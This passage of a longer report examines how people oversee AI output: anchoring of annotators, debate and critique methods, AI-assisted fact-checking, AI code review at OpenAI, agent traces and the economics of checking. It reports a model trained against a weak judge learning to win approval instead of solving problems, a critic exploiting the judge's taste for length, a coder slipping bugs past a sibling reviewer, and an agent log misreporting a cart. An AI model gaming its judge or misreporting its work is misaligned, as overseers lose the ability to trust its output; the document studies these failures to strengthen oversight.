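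This doesn't prove that the unaided key was better. The labels are subjective, unaided annotators often disagreed, and there were no expert answers to compare with. People choosing among 20 labels may have overlooked some that GPT-4 correctly noticed, in which case 0.47 was too low. But we can't tell from the second key whether they did, because it could have moved towards GPT-4 in the same way if GPT-4 had been wrong.

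### Why agreement between annotators stops being evidence

Researchers often judge label quality by how much annotators agree, which makes sense if the annotators work independently. Suppose each of five people has a 20% chance of wrongly applying a label to a particular quote, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that a majority makes the mistake is about 6%, and the chance that all five do is about 1 in 3,000.

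If all five instead see the same wrong suggestion, and it raises each person's chance of error to 60%, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, so voting is worse than asking one person. All five make the same mistake 8% of the time, about 240 times as often as before. Someone checking the labels would see more unanimous answers and might conclude that the annotators had become more reliable.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, warn that studies reporting good results from AI-suggested labels often rely on agreement of this kind. In their own experiment, which used a task with definite answers, 2,784 people were asked to check suggested figures for companies' carbon dioxide emissions against tables in the companies' reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more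 wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting a figure saved them work. An employer could reduce this temptation by making both choices take similar effort, for example by asking annotators to click on the right number in the table even when they agree with the suggestion.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age or other demographics did. Sceptics caught more errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more of them. So annotators who are all enthusiastic about AI may agree with one another because they saw the same suggestions and share an outlook, rather than because their answers are right.

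The same problem can undermine tests of whether an AI can replace human annotators. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, describes a test that compares the AI with at least three people on 50 to 100 examples. The AI passes if it matches the group's consensus as well as an individual person does. If those people had seen the AI's suggestions, the AI could pass because they had copied them.

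### Keeping the answer key independent

One remedy is to have annotators judge each item before anyone considers a model's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo does this when labeling sentences by what they imply about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. The company then uses disagreements between the annotators and the model to choose which labels to check again, since it doesn't have the resources to recheck all of its roughly 195,000 texts.

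Rechecking only the disagreements would bring the AI's influence back in. Suppose an answer key has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the AI agrees with 900 of them. Both are wrong on 50 of those 900. On the other 100, the AI is right 40 times and the key 60 times. The AI's true accuracy is therefore 89%, and its accuracy measured against the key is 90%. A careful expert who rechecks the 100 disagreements will change 40 labels to match the AI. The AI's measured accuracy then rises to 94%, further from the true 89%, even though every correction was right. The 50 shared mistakes stay in the key because nobody rechecked them.

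Gao and colleagues rechecked some agreements too, about one for every two disagreements, and a senior expert audited random labels. A company that samples this way should weight the results by how common agreements and disagreements are, or the disagreements will count for too much.

Another approach is to keep showing suggestions and correct for their effect afterwards. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), which deals with labels for objects in images, uses a correction that is essentially

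B = (A − δ) / (1 − δ)

Here A is the share of annotators who accept the proposed label, and δ is the extra acceptance that comes from proposing it. It is as if a share δ of annotators accept whatever they see, and the rest accept only a label they would have chosen themselves. If 80% accept a label and δ is 0.3, the corrected share is 0.5/0.7, or 71%. If 60% accept it, the corrected share is 43%, which is no longer a majority. The weakness is that δ is an average. People may accept nearly any label proposed for a blurred shape in the distance but hardly any wrong label for a bus in the foreground, so a single correction would be too small for the shape and too large for the bus.

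Estimating δ already requires labels made without suggestions, which take longer per image, so it may be simpler to use those labels as the test. If annotators label 400 random examples without help and the AI matches 80% of them, the margin of error is about four percentage points. A company could then use suggestions for the thousands of examples in its training data and still have a test that the AI did not influence.

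### Critiques and debates

Withholding AI help works only if people can do the task alone. A rater may be unable to judge a long mathematical argument or a medical answer full of unfamiliar studies, and may reward whichever answer looks better. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI on work like this, often with help from AI. That help has to make raters more accurate, not just more likely to agree with the system they are judging.

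An AI can help by writing a critique that points out possible flaws in an answer. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, did this for code. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

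*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier research on debate. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate was not consistently better than letting an AI judge answer directly.

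People can also appear to supervise an AI well when they mostly defer to it. In an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest, which works only while people know things the AI doesn't.

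Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people answered hard questions, of which GPT-4 got 75% right. Reading arguments for both answers before talking to the AI didn't help overall, but it did help when the AI was wrong. In the second, people researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. So a rater who feels surer of an AI's answer after researching it may still be wrong.

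Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time.

Because the judges answered first, the experiment shows how much their scores changed, but debate may not have caused all of the 16-point rise. Random guessing would give 50%, so the judges started unusually low and finished only somewhat above chance. Part of the rise could have come from bad luck on the first attempt that didn't recur on the second. The two groups' final scores differed by nine points, which could also be due to chance with roughly a hundred people in each group.

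Combining judges' votes helped more than having the judges talk. Group votes were 43.1% accurate before the debate and 62.5% accurate after it. In another condition, judges who discussed the debate with each other scored 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. This fits the earlier point about independent errors, since discussion lets one judge's mistake spread to the others.

The same debates gave mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, on disputed claims about COVID-19, AI judges with assigned human profiles reached 78.5% after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

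Debate may be more useful in training, where the AI has thousands of chances to learn what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, so the model was learning to get the judge's approval instead of solving the problems. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers, which developers don't have for most difficult work, reached 77.3%.

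The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, apparently because the judge favoured long arguments, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. People may have different weaknesses from this judge, but the experiment suggests that developers should test whether a helper also persuades judges when it is wrong.

A method that works today may also fail with stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises Joshua Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, but all four games succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

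### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied checking whether an AI's statements are true, a task that raters already find hard. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Specially trained raters had decided whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers used the raters' majority verdict as the answer key.

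The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, excluded runs whose output was in the wrong format, and took the most common verdict from the rest. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. If 24 of 40 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" and the confidence was 0.60.

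The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Online raters working without it were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix gives the majority figure as 84.7%, still below the AI's.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, with a confidence of 0.62 or lower, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct sentences.

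Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with those 280 sentences, even though it judged them less accurately than people did. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using separate groups of about 70 raters. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
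| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The AI's reasoning and judgments made raters much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, which is over-reliance. The two effects nearly cancelled out, as they did in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment with student grades. Search results and selected quotations alone helped less when the AI was right but did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

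This is probably because some of the evidence behind a wrong verdict can still be right. Suppose Gemini writes that a bridge opened in 1932. The fact-checker finds a page that gives the date as 1934, but explains the difference by saying that the first section opened in 1932. A rater who sees only the page may well mark the sentence inaccurate, while one who also reads the explanation may accept it.

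An AI that shows a rater evidence without giving a verdict still has some influence, because it chooses what the rater reads. If it selects only pages that repeat a common myth, the rater may never see the correction. The experiment tested a system that searched for good evidence, so it provides little evidence about a system that has learned to select whatever raters find convincing.

Other forms of help fell between these results or had little effect. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its judgment with its confidence. When they saw only its judgment, they were less accurate on the cases it got wrong, but the drop could be due to chance. Raters who saw a one-round debate, with the AI's full case for each verdict, were right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from having no help. This was not a strong test of debate, because these raters had twice as much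 text to read as any other group and the model had no training in arguing both sides. Every form of help made raters slower.

### When raters got better at the task

With more raters per sentence, majority votes by raters who saw search results and evidence were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. But the raters who had help worked later, and some had taken part in earlier rounds, so the two-point gain combines the effects of evidence and practice.

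A further round gave a fairer comparison, because raters from the same practised pool worked with and without help over the same period. Without help, their individual accuracy on all the sentences had risen to 82.7%.

| Help for the human raters | Combined accuracy of people and AI |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and judgments | 89.3% |
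| The same, with confidence as well | 88.9% |

The benefit of showing raters evidence had almost disappeared, and showing them the AI's full output made them less accurate. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, individual raters were right 74.1% of the time with no help and 70.0% with the full output. They may have become good enough at searching that the AI's quotations added little, while its arguments could still lead them to abandon a correct answer.

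So the AI's effect on the same task went from helpful to neutral or harmful as people improved. An employer who tested the full output on new raters would have seen no significant effect on accuracy and might have kept it for convenience. Repeating the test every few months with a small unaided group would reveal the later harm. It would also show whether raters who are always given evidence learn to search as well as those who aren't, which the study did not test.

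### Checking where the AI is unsure

Assigning people the cases where the AI is least confident is appealing because it concentrates their effort where the AI makes the most mistakes. In the DeepMind study, this rule let people improve on an AI that was better than they were overall. Rastogi and colleagues' policy of giving people more time on low-confidence answers uses the same reasoning. But the rule's success depends on several conditions.

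People have to be more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive. They were on the 280 sentences, because their accuracy fell less than the AI's as the AI became less sure. If they had struggled as much as the AI with the same sentences, replacing its verdicts would have added work and gained nothing. Showing people the AI's reasoning increases this risk, because it makes their mistakes more like the AI's.

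The AI also has to be more confident in its good answers than in its bad ones. Ideally its confidence is calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked recent models to state their confidence on multiple-choice questions. The models were usually right more often when they were more confident, but many were far too confident. On questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average. The best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, overstated its accuracy by 10 percentage points, and one model overstated it by almost 60.

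The rule can still work if the AI is overconfident. If an AI reports 95% confidence when it should report 80%, and 80% when it should report 60%, its answers are still in the right order, and a team can find a suitable threshold by checking a sample. Jain and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they reported the results, so the gain may be a little smaller on new sentences. They also measured confidence by running the model 50 times, which may be too expensive for a company to do for every answer.

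How well a system ranks its own answers can matter more than small differences in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks.

The most serious limitation is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, 111 of them in the 280 low-confidence sentences that people checked and 125 in the 1,638 sentences that nobody checked. Even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. The study achieved 91.3%, and about three quarters of the remaining errors were the AI's confident mistakes.

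Using the same raters' verdicts on the sentences the AI was confident about would have lowered accuracy, because the AI was right on about 92% of those sentences and the raters' majority was right on at most 87%. Finding the AI's mistakes there takes someone more accurate than the AI, such as the specially trained raters who made the answer key, but they could not check everything.

Checking random samples can help estimate how many confident answers are wrong. Choi and colleagues recommend dividing answers into bands by confidence, checking a random sample from each, and weighting each result by the size of its band. Suppose an AI gives 900 confident answers and 100 unsure ones. A team checks all the unsure answers and finds 40 mistakes, then checks a random 90 of the confident ones and finds five. At that rate, about 50 of the 900 confident answers would be wrong, more than in the unsure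 group. The estimated overall accuracy is 0.9 × 85/90 + 0.1 × 60/100, or 91%.

This works even if the AI's confidence is badly calibrated, because the method uses confidence only to sort the answers into bands. When Choi and colleagues simulated checks of 200 answers by GPT-5.5, the estimates were typically off by 2.5 percentage points if each band was sampled in proportion to its size. They were off by 4.6 points if every band got the same number of checks, because most of the answers fell into a few bands, which were then checked too little.

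Using a second AI to check the first saves less human work than its accuracy suggests. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a checker that approved everything would also be about 81% accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when checking GPT-5.5, but it approved too many wrong answers to be of much use. Choi and colleagues calculated that measuring and correcting for its errors would take four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. Only six of the 56 model pairs they tested on text questions saved any human labels.

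*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes newer methods that let an AI judge decide only when it is confident enough and that guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people on those decisions. The guarantee depends on the quality of the human labels it is based on. If the labelers had seen the AI's verdicts first, those verdicts would have influenced their labels, and the guaranteed rate would overstate how often the AI agrees with independent human judgment.

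In the DeepMind study, a random tenth of the sentences the AI judged confidently would be 164 sentences, including about 12 of its 125 confident mistakes. Trained fact-checkers could check those sentences without seeing the AI's verdicts or reasoning. This would correct few of the errors, but if a later sample of the same size contained 25 mistakes, the developers would know that the AI's confidence had become a worse guide to which sentences people could safely leave unchecked.

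## Code and research at AI companies, and how the AI's share is counted

Companies that build AI models also use them to write code and do research. In 2026, two of these companies published figures on how much of that work AI does. The figures range from about 12% to over 90%, largely because they measure different things.

### One task, three percentages

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave investors the highest figure. Its registration statement for its share sale, filed in October and updated in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A month before that filing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Google DeepMind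 counted the code changes that still needed people. About 88% needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and the other 12% did not.

| Figure | What the company counts | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Code contributions | Did Claude write this? |
| 26% | Research and development work | Did Claude lead this, in the judgment of Anthropic's models? |
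| 88% | Code changes | Did a person have to steer or contribute? |

All three can describe the same work. Suppose an engineer decides that a program should save its progress more often and tells an AI how to do it. The AI writes 500 lines, and the engineer corrects ten of them. The AI wrote 98% of the lines but led none of the work, and the change needed a person. This division of labour seems to be common. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

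Google's figures differ in the same way. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generates three quarters of the company's new code, which developers then review. That is compatible with people contributing to 88% of changes at Google's AI lab.

The 88% also includes any change that a person influenced, whether they rewrote half of the code or answered a single question. AI could have led many of those changes, so we can't subtract 88% from 100% and compare the result with Anthropic's 26%.

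### More code, and somewhat faster research

The AI's share of code also depends on the total amount of code. Anthropic told investors that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, the remaining 10% would be over 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers are probably not typing that much more, so Claude's share may be closer to 98%, or the rest may include code that other software generated. At 98%, engineers could be writing about as many lines as they did in 2024, even though their share has fallen to 2%.

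Much of the extra code may not be worth much. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued in a post that AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. It guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. Anthropic's own assessment in August was similar. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, and that Anthropic's research was significantly faster but, in the company's view, not yet twice as fast.

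If writing code took 30% of the time a research project needs, and AI made it instant, the project would take 70% as long, making it about 1.43 times as fast (1/0.7). To double the speed, AI would have to remove half of the project's total time, which includes time spent choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish.

Even with a reliable figure for productivity, people could disagree about how much a productivity gain speeds up research. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the productivity boost it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making staff work five times as fast would be enough.

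The share of code lines written by AI is a poor measure of how much AI has influenced the direction or pace of research. The total number of lines matters for checking, because someone has to review them, whoever wrote them.

### When Claude rates Claude's share

The 26% figure comes closer to measuring influence, since leading a project means deciding what happens in it. But Anthropic's own models made the ratings, because people would need a very long time to read the records of a whole company's research. A model may share the habits of the model it is rating, so if Claude tends to treat a long, confident plan as leadership, it may give another copy of Claude too much credit for writing one.

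A rater can also judge only what the records contain. A researcher might work out an experiment over lunch and type one sentence to Claude, which then produces 40 pages of code and analysis. In the record, Claude would seem to have done nearly everything. But if Claude suggests an idea on Monday and the researcher gives it as an instruction on Thursday, a rater who reads only Thursday's session will credit the researcher. A human rater with the same records could make the same mistakes.

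In February, the rater can't often have wrongly credited Claude with leading human-led work. If it had done so for 10% of that work, it would have reported about 10% even if Claude had led nothing, but it reported less than 1%. By August, though, Claude was probably doing more of the work in projects that people led, which would make those projects easier to misclassify. If a newer model did the rating in August, the standards may also have changed.

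Anthropic could correct for such mistakes if it knew how common they were:

true share = (rated share − false positives) / (1 − false positives − false negatives)

False positives are the share of human-led work that the model rates as AI-led, and false negatives are the share of AI-led work that it rates as human-led. If these rates are 10% and 20%, and the model rates 26% of all work as AI-led, the true share is 0.16/0.70, or 23%. If both rates are 20%, the true share is only 10%. The increase from under 1% would still be large in either case, but its size depends heavily on the rater's error rates.

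To estimate the two error rates, people who know the projects could rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. They would have to look beyond the overall level of agreement. In February, a rater that always answered "a person led this" would have been right over 99% of the time. One remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

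*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which two graders judge 100 items. They both pass 85, both fail five and disagree on ten. They agree on 90%, but each passes 90 items, so chance alone would give 82% agreement. Kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Some measures don't require judging whether the person or the AI led the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes, among other things, tracking how researchers divide their time. If they spent 20 hours a week designing experiments in February and two in August, AI has probably taken over some of the decisions, although they may just be designing experiments faster.

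Another option is to compare Claude's decisions directly with a researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This comparison is useful because the researcher's own choice is known, but it only measures whether Claude could have made the decision. To measure Claude's contribution, a company would also have to record how often researchers change their choice after seeing Claude's.

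### A model that reviews every change

Whatever the exact shares, people can't read everything the AI produces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents (an agent is an AI that carries out a task over many steps) were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all their agents' output.

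OpenAI responded by having a model read the code first, a practical form of scalable oversight. Engineers normally submit code as a pull request, a package of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) says that OpenAI's code review model now reviews every pull request in the company's internal repositories, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive.

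The model does much better when it can see all of a project's code than when it sees only the lines that changed. Suppose an engineer changes a function so that it returns a distance in feet instead of metres. The changed lines may look fine, but another file still treats the number as metres, and a reviewer who can't see that file can't find the error. Trębacz adds that even with all the code, the model often doesn't know what the developer intended or have the full environment in which the code will run.

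Instructions can change how many comments an AI reviewer makes. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to list every possible issue, it found more of the real problems but raised many false alarms. Telling it to report only serious bugs reduced the false alarms but made it miss more problems. Further training greatly increased the reviewer's precision, the share of its comments that are right.

Trębacz suggests that a comment is worth making if the harm it could prevent outweighs the time needed to check it and the cost of a false claim. If p is the chance that the comment is right, this is roughly

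p × cost of the bug > cost of checking + (1 − p) × cost of a false claim

Suppose an AI reviewer's comment has a 10% chance of finding a bug that would take 20 hours to repair. Checking the comment takes 15 minutes, and a false claim wastes another 15. On average, the comment would save two hours and take up just under half an hour, so the reviewer should make it. But nine in ten such comments would be wrong, and developers would probably dislike them. A company that trained its reviewer only to win positive reactions could lose some of its most valuable warnings.

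### What developers' reactions leave out

Positive reactions are evidence that developers find the comments useful, but they are almost no evidence of how many errors the model missed, because nobody can react to a comment it didn't make. If the model makes 100 comments and 85 identify real bugs, it has found 85% of the bugs if there were 100 and 10% if there were 850, and developers might react the same way in both cases.

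The reactions are also an imperfect guide to whether the comments are correct. Trębacz describes dismissing the model's comments several times and realising only after an hour's investigation that they were right. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it hard to judge code they didn't maintain. Some wrong comments presumably get a thumbs-up because they look right.

OpenAI has other measures, such as how many comments lead a developer to change the code and how many issues remain. A code change is better evidence than a reaction because it takes effort, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed, since a colleague or an automated test might have caught the same bug. Trębacz reports that some people have started to treat the model's approval as a sign that code is safe to deploy. OpenAI monitors this and did not consider it a big problem in late 2025, but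 a human reviewer who relies on that approval may find fewer bugs than one working alone.

To measure this, OpenAI could use a mild form of random withholding. It could hide the model's comments on some pull requests until the human reviewer has finished, then show them before anyone merges the code, so the comments could still prevent harm.

Measuring how many bugs the reviewer misses requires a different test. In another of Jarmak's examples, a random sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so one miss moves the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points if there were 40 defective items. A company could collect 40 old changes that later caused problems, mix them with harmless ones and run the reviewer on them all. It should choose bugs the model could not have read about in training. The result would cover only bugs that someone eventually noticed,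 but it would estimate misses much better than any number of thumbs-up ratings.

OpenAI's reviewer and the model that writes much of the code are both part of Codex, its coding system. Trębacz warns that the model could therefore tend to produce code that gets past the reviewer. This could happen unintentionally. For example, if the model has not learned that a certain library behaves oddly on leap days, it may write a leap-day bug and then approve it. The test with old changes should include plenty of bugs that Codex wrote, because a reviewer that catches people's mistakes may do worse on Codex's.

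### Reading an agent's record of its steps

Engineers can also check an agent by reading its trace, the record of what it did and why. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on whether traces help. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web, writes files and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

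In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. The trace showed the agent's plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, these are the results:

| Task | Attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

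People working with the agent got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, although they could watch it and edit its plan. They found its traces long and repetitive. Nobody did the tasks without the agent, so the study doesn't show how many of the errors the agent caused.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The participant could have checked the cart in a few seconds. Any trace is the agent's own account of its work, so someone who reads it carefully can still approve a result that doesn't exist.

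The second study compared three shorter ways to present a finished task. People found the most errors with a specification that listed what the task required, fewer with a design based on citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart made this worse, since a sensible plan can hide a badly executed step. In the recipe task, for instance, looking through the site's appetizer section was a good plan, but the agent often failed to scroll down.

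For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People took less time to find errors with the new interface (g = −0.65). Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and with 12 people the true effect could be a moderate gain or a small loss. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

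Engineers with a clearer record might request fewer second reviews even though they miss just as many errors, like the radiology residents who grew more confident after seeing an AI's findings. The time saved is still valuable, and a company could use it to check results directly, as with the cart.

### A program for library fines

An invented example shows why the number of lines is a poor guide to what to check. A librarian wants a program that calculates late fees and asks a chatbot what rules other libraries use. The chatbot suggests 20 cents a day with a $10 limit, and the librarian writes a four-line specification with those rules. An AI then writes 200 lines of code and 96 lines of tests, which compare the code's results with expected answers. A second AI reviews and approves everything.

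The specification doesn't state whether the $10 limit applies to each book or to each borrower. The librarian meant each borrower, but the AI's code applies it to each book.

| Part | Lines | Who typed it | A decision it contains | Where that decision came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4 | Librarian | The limit is $10 | The chatbot |
| Code | 200 | AI | The limit applies to each book | AI |
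| Tests | 96 | AI | Three books, each 60 days late, cost $30 | AI |
| Review | 0 | Nobody | The program is ready to use | A second AI |

Each of the three books would cost $12 without a limit, so the program charges $30 where the librarian wanted $10. All the tests pass, because the same misreading produced both the code and the expected answer. Jarmak argues more generally that passing tests may not show whether the tests covered the behaviour that mattered, or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

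The AI wrote 296 of the 300 lines, or 98.7%. This count attributes the specification to the librarian, though the chatbot supplied its main numbers. It also treats a line of tests like any other line, even though the tests determine what everyone else will accept as correct. Suppose the librarian replaces one test line with "three books, each 60 days late, cost $10". The AI's share falls only to 98.3%, but the program fails the test and the AI has to fix the error. The change would also be tiny if measured by edit distance.

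Using a different company's model as the second reviewer might not have caught the mistake. Applying the limit to each book is a reasonable reading of the specification, and only the librarian had the information that would rule it out. The reviewer could have pointed out the ambiguity, but the code and tests agreed with each other, which made it easy to miss.

It would help more if the librarian wrote down the right fee for five or six cases before seeing any code or tests. This is an answer-first protocol for software. Each case where the AI's tests give a different fee reveals a mistake or an unstated assumption, without the librarian having to read any of the 200 lines. The cases should include awkward ones, such as several overdue books or a week when the library is closed, since one book returned three days late would cost 60 cents under either reading.

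The librarian could treat the $10 limit the same way, by deciding what seems fair before asking the chatbot. Otherwise, even a perfect program would enforce a limit the librarian might not have chosen alone, and no test of the code would reveal that.

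## Proposals for setting the amount of checking

The librarian can work out five or six fees in a few minutes, so it hardly matters whether five or six is exactly the right number. An insurer that decides 10,000 claims a month with an AI's help has to choose the amount of checking more carefully, because each extra minute per claim adds more than 160 hours of work a month.

The basic rule is to keep checking until the next unit of effort would cost more than the harm it prevents. For one claim, the expected harm from the AI's errors is

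expected harm = p × r × L

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, r is the chance that its error reaches the final judgment, and L is the loss if it does. If a check with effort s catches a share φ(s) of those errors, it prevents φ(s) × p × r × L of harm.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, staff go along with a fifth of its errors, and each mistaken decision costs $1,000. The expected harm is $4 per claim. A second reviewer who costs $5 per claim and catches half of the errors prevents only $2 of harm, so the insurer shouldn't pay for one. If staff went along with four fifths of the errors, the reviewer would prevent $8 of harm and be worth the money.

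Partial influence adds the factor r to the rule. Most models of checking set r to 1, as if a person had no view of their own and could only catch the AI's error or pass it on. In the Milan mammogram experiment, radiologists followed 36% of wrong suggestions when they saw the suggestions first. At that rate, setting r to 1 would overstate the harm almost threefold. Too low an estimate of r would lead to too little checking. Some newer models allow for partial influence. For example, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who has private information, receives an AI's recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly.

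The rule leaves out the mistakes that staff would make without the AI. A second reviewer may catch some of those too, so the insurer should include them in the expected harm.

### When a rational worker stops checking

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) works out how much a worker would check if they weighed only their own gains and losses. The worker can do a task by hand or give it to an AI. If they give it to the AI, they choose how much effort, s, to put into verifying the result, between 0 and 1, and redo the task if they find an error.

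Redoing a task takes time and doesn't always succeed. The value to the worker of catching an error is therefore

V = (benefit of success + loss from failure) × chance that redoing works − cost of redoing

The AI is wrong with probability p, and the worker catches a share φ(s) of its errors, so the net gain from checking is

p × V × φ(s) − cost of s

This is the basic rule with r set to 1 and V in place of L.

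Suppose V is 8, effort s subtracts s from the gain, and the share of errors caught is 1 − e^(−5s), where e is about 2.718. With this formula, early effort finds the obvious errors and later effort finds fewer. If the AI is 90% accurate, the net gain is 0.8 × (1 − e^(−5s)) − s. More effort adds value at a rate of 4e^(−5s) and subtracts it at a rate of 1. These rates are equal when e^(−5s) is a quarter, so the best effort is about 0.28, which catches 75% of the errors. If the AI is 98% accurate, even the first bit of effort adds value at a rate of only 0.02 × 8 × 5 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the best effort is zero.

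| AI accuracy | Best effort for the worker | Share of AI errors caught | Uncaught errors per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.28 | 75% | 25 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 50% | 25 |
| 97% | 0.04 | 17% | 25 |
| 98% | 0 | 0% | 20 |

As the AI's accuracy improves from 90% to 97.5%, the worker checks less, so the number of uncaught errors stays the same and the improvement only saves the worker effort. The exact balance depends on the formula for catching errors, but the example shows why an employer might buy a much better AI and see no fewer mistakes.

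### Sudden changes in how people work

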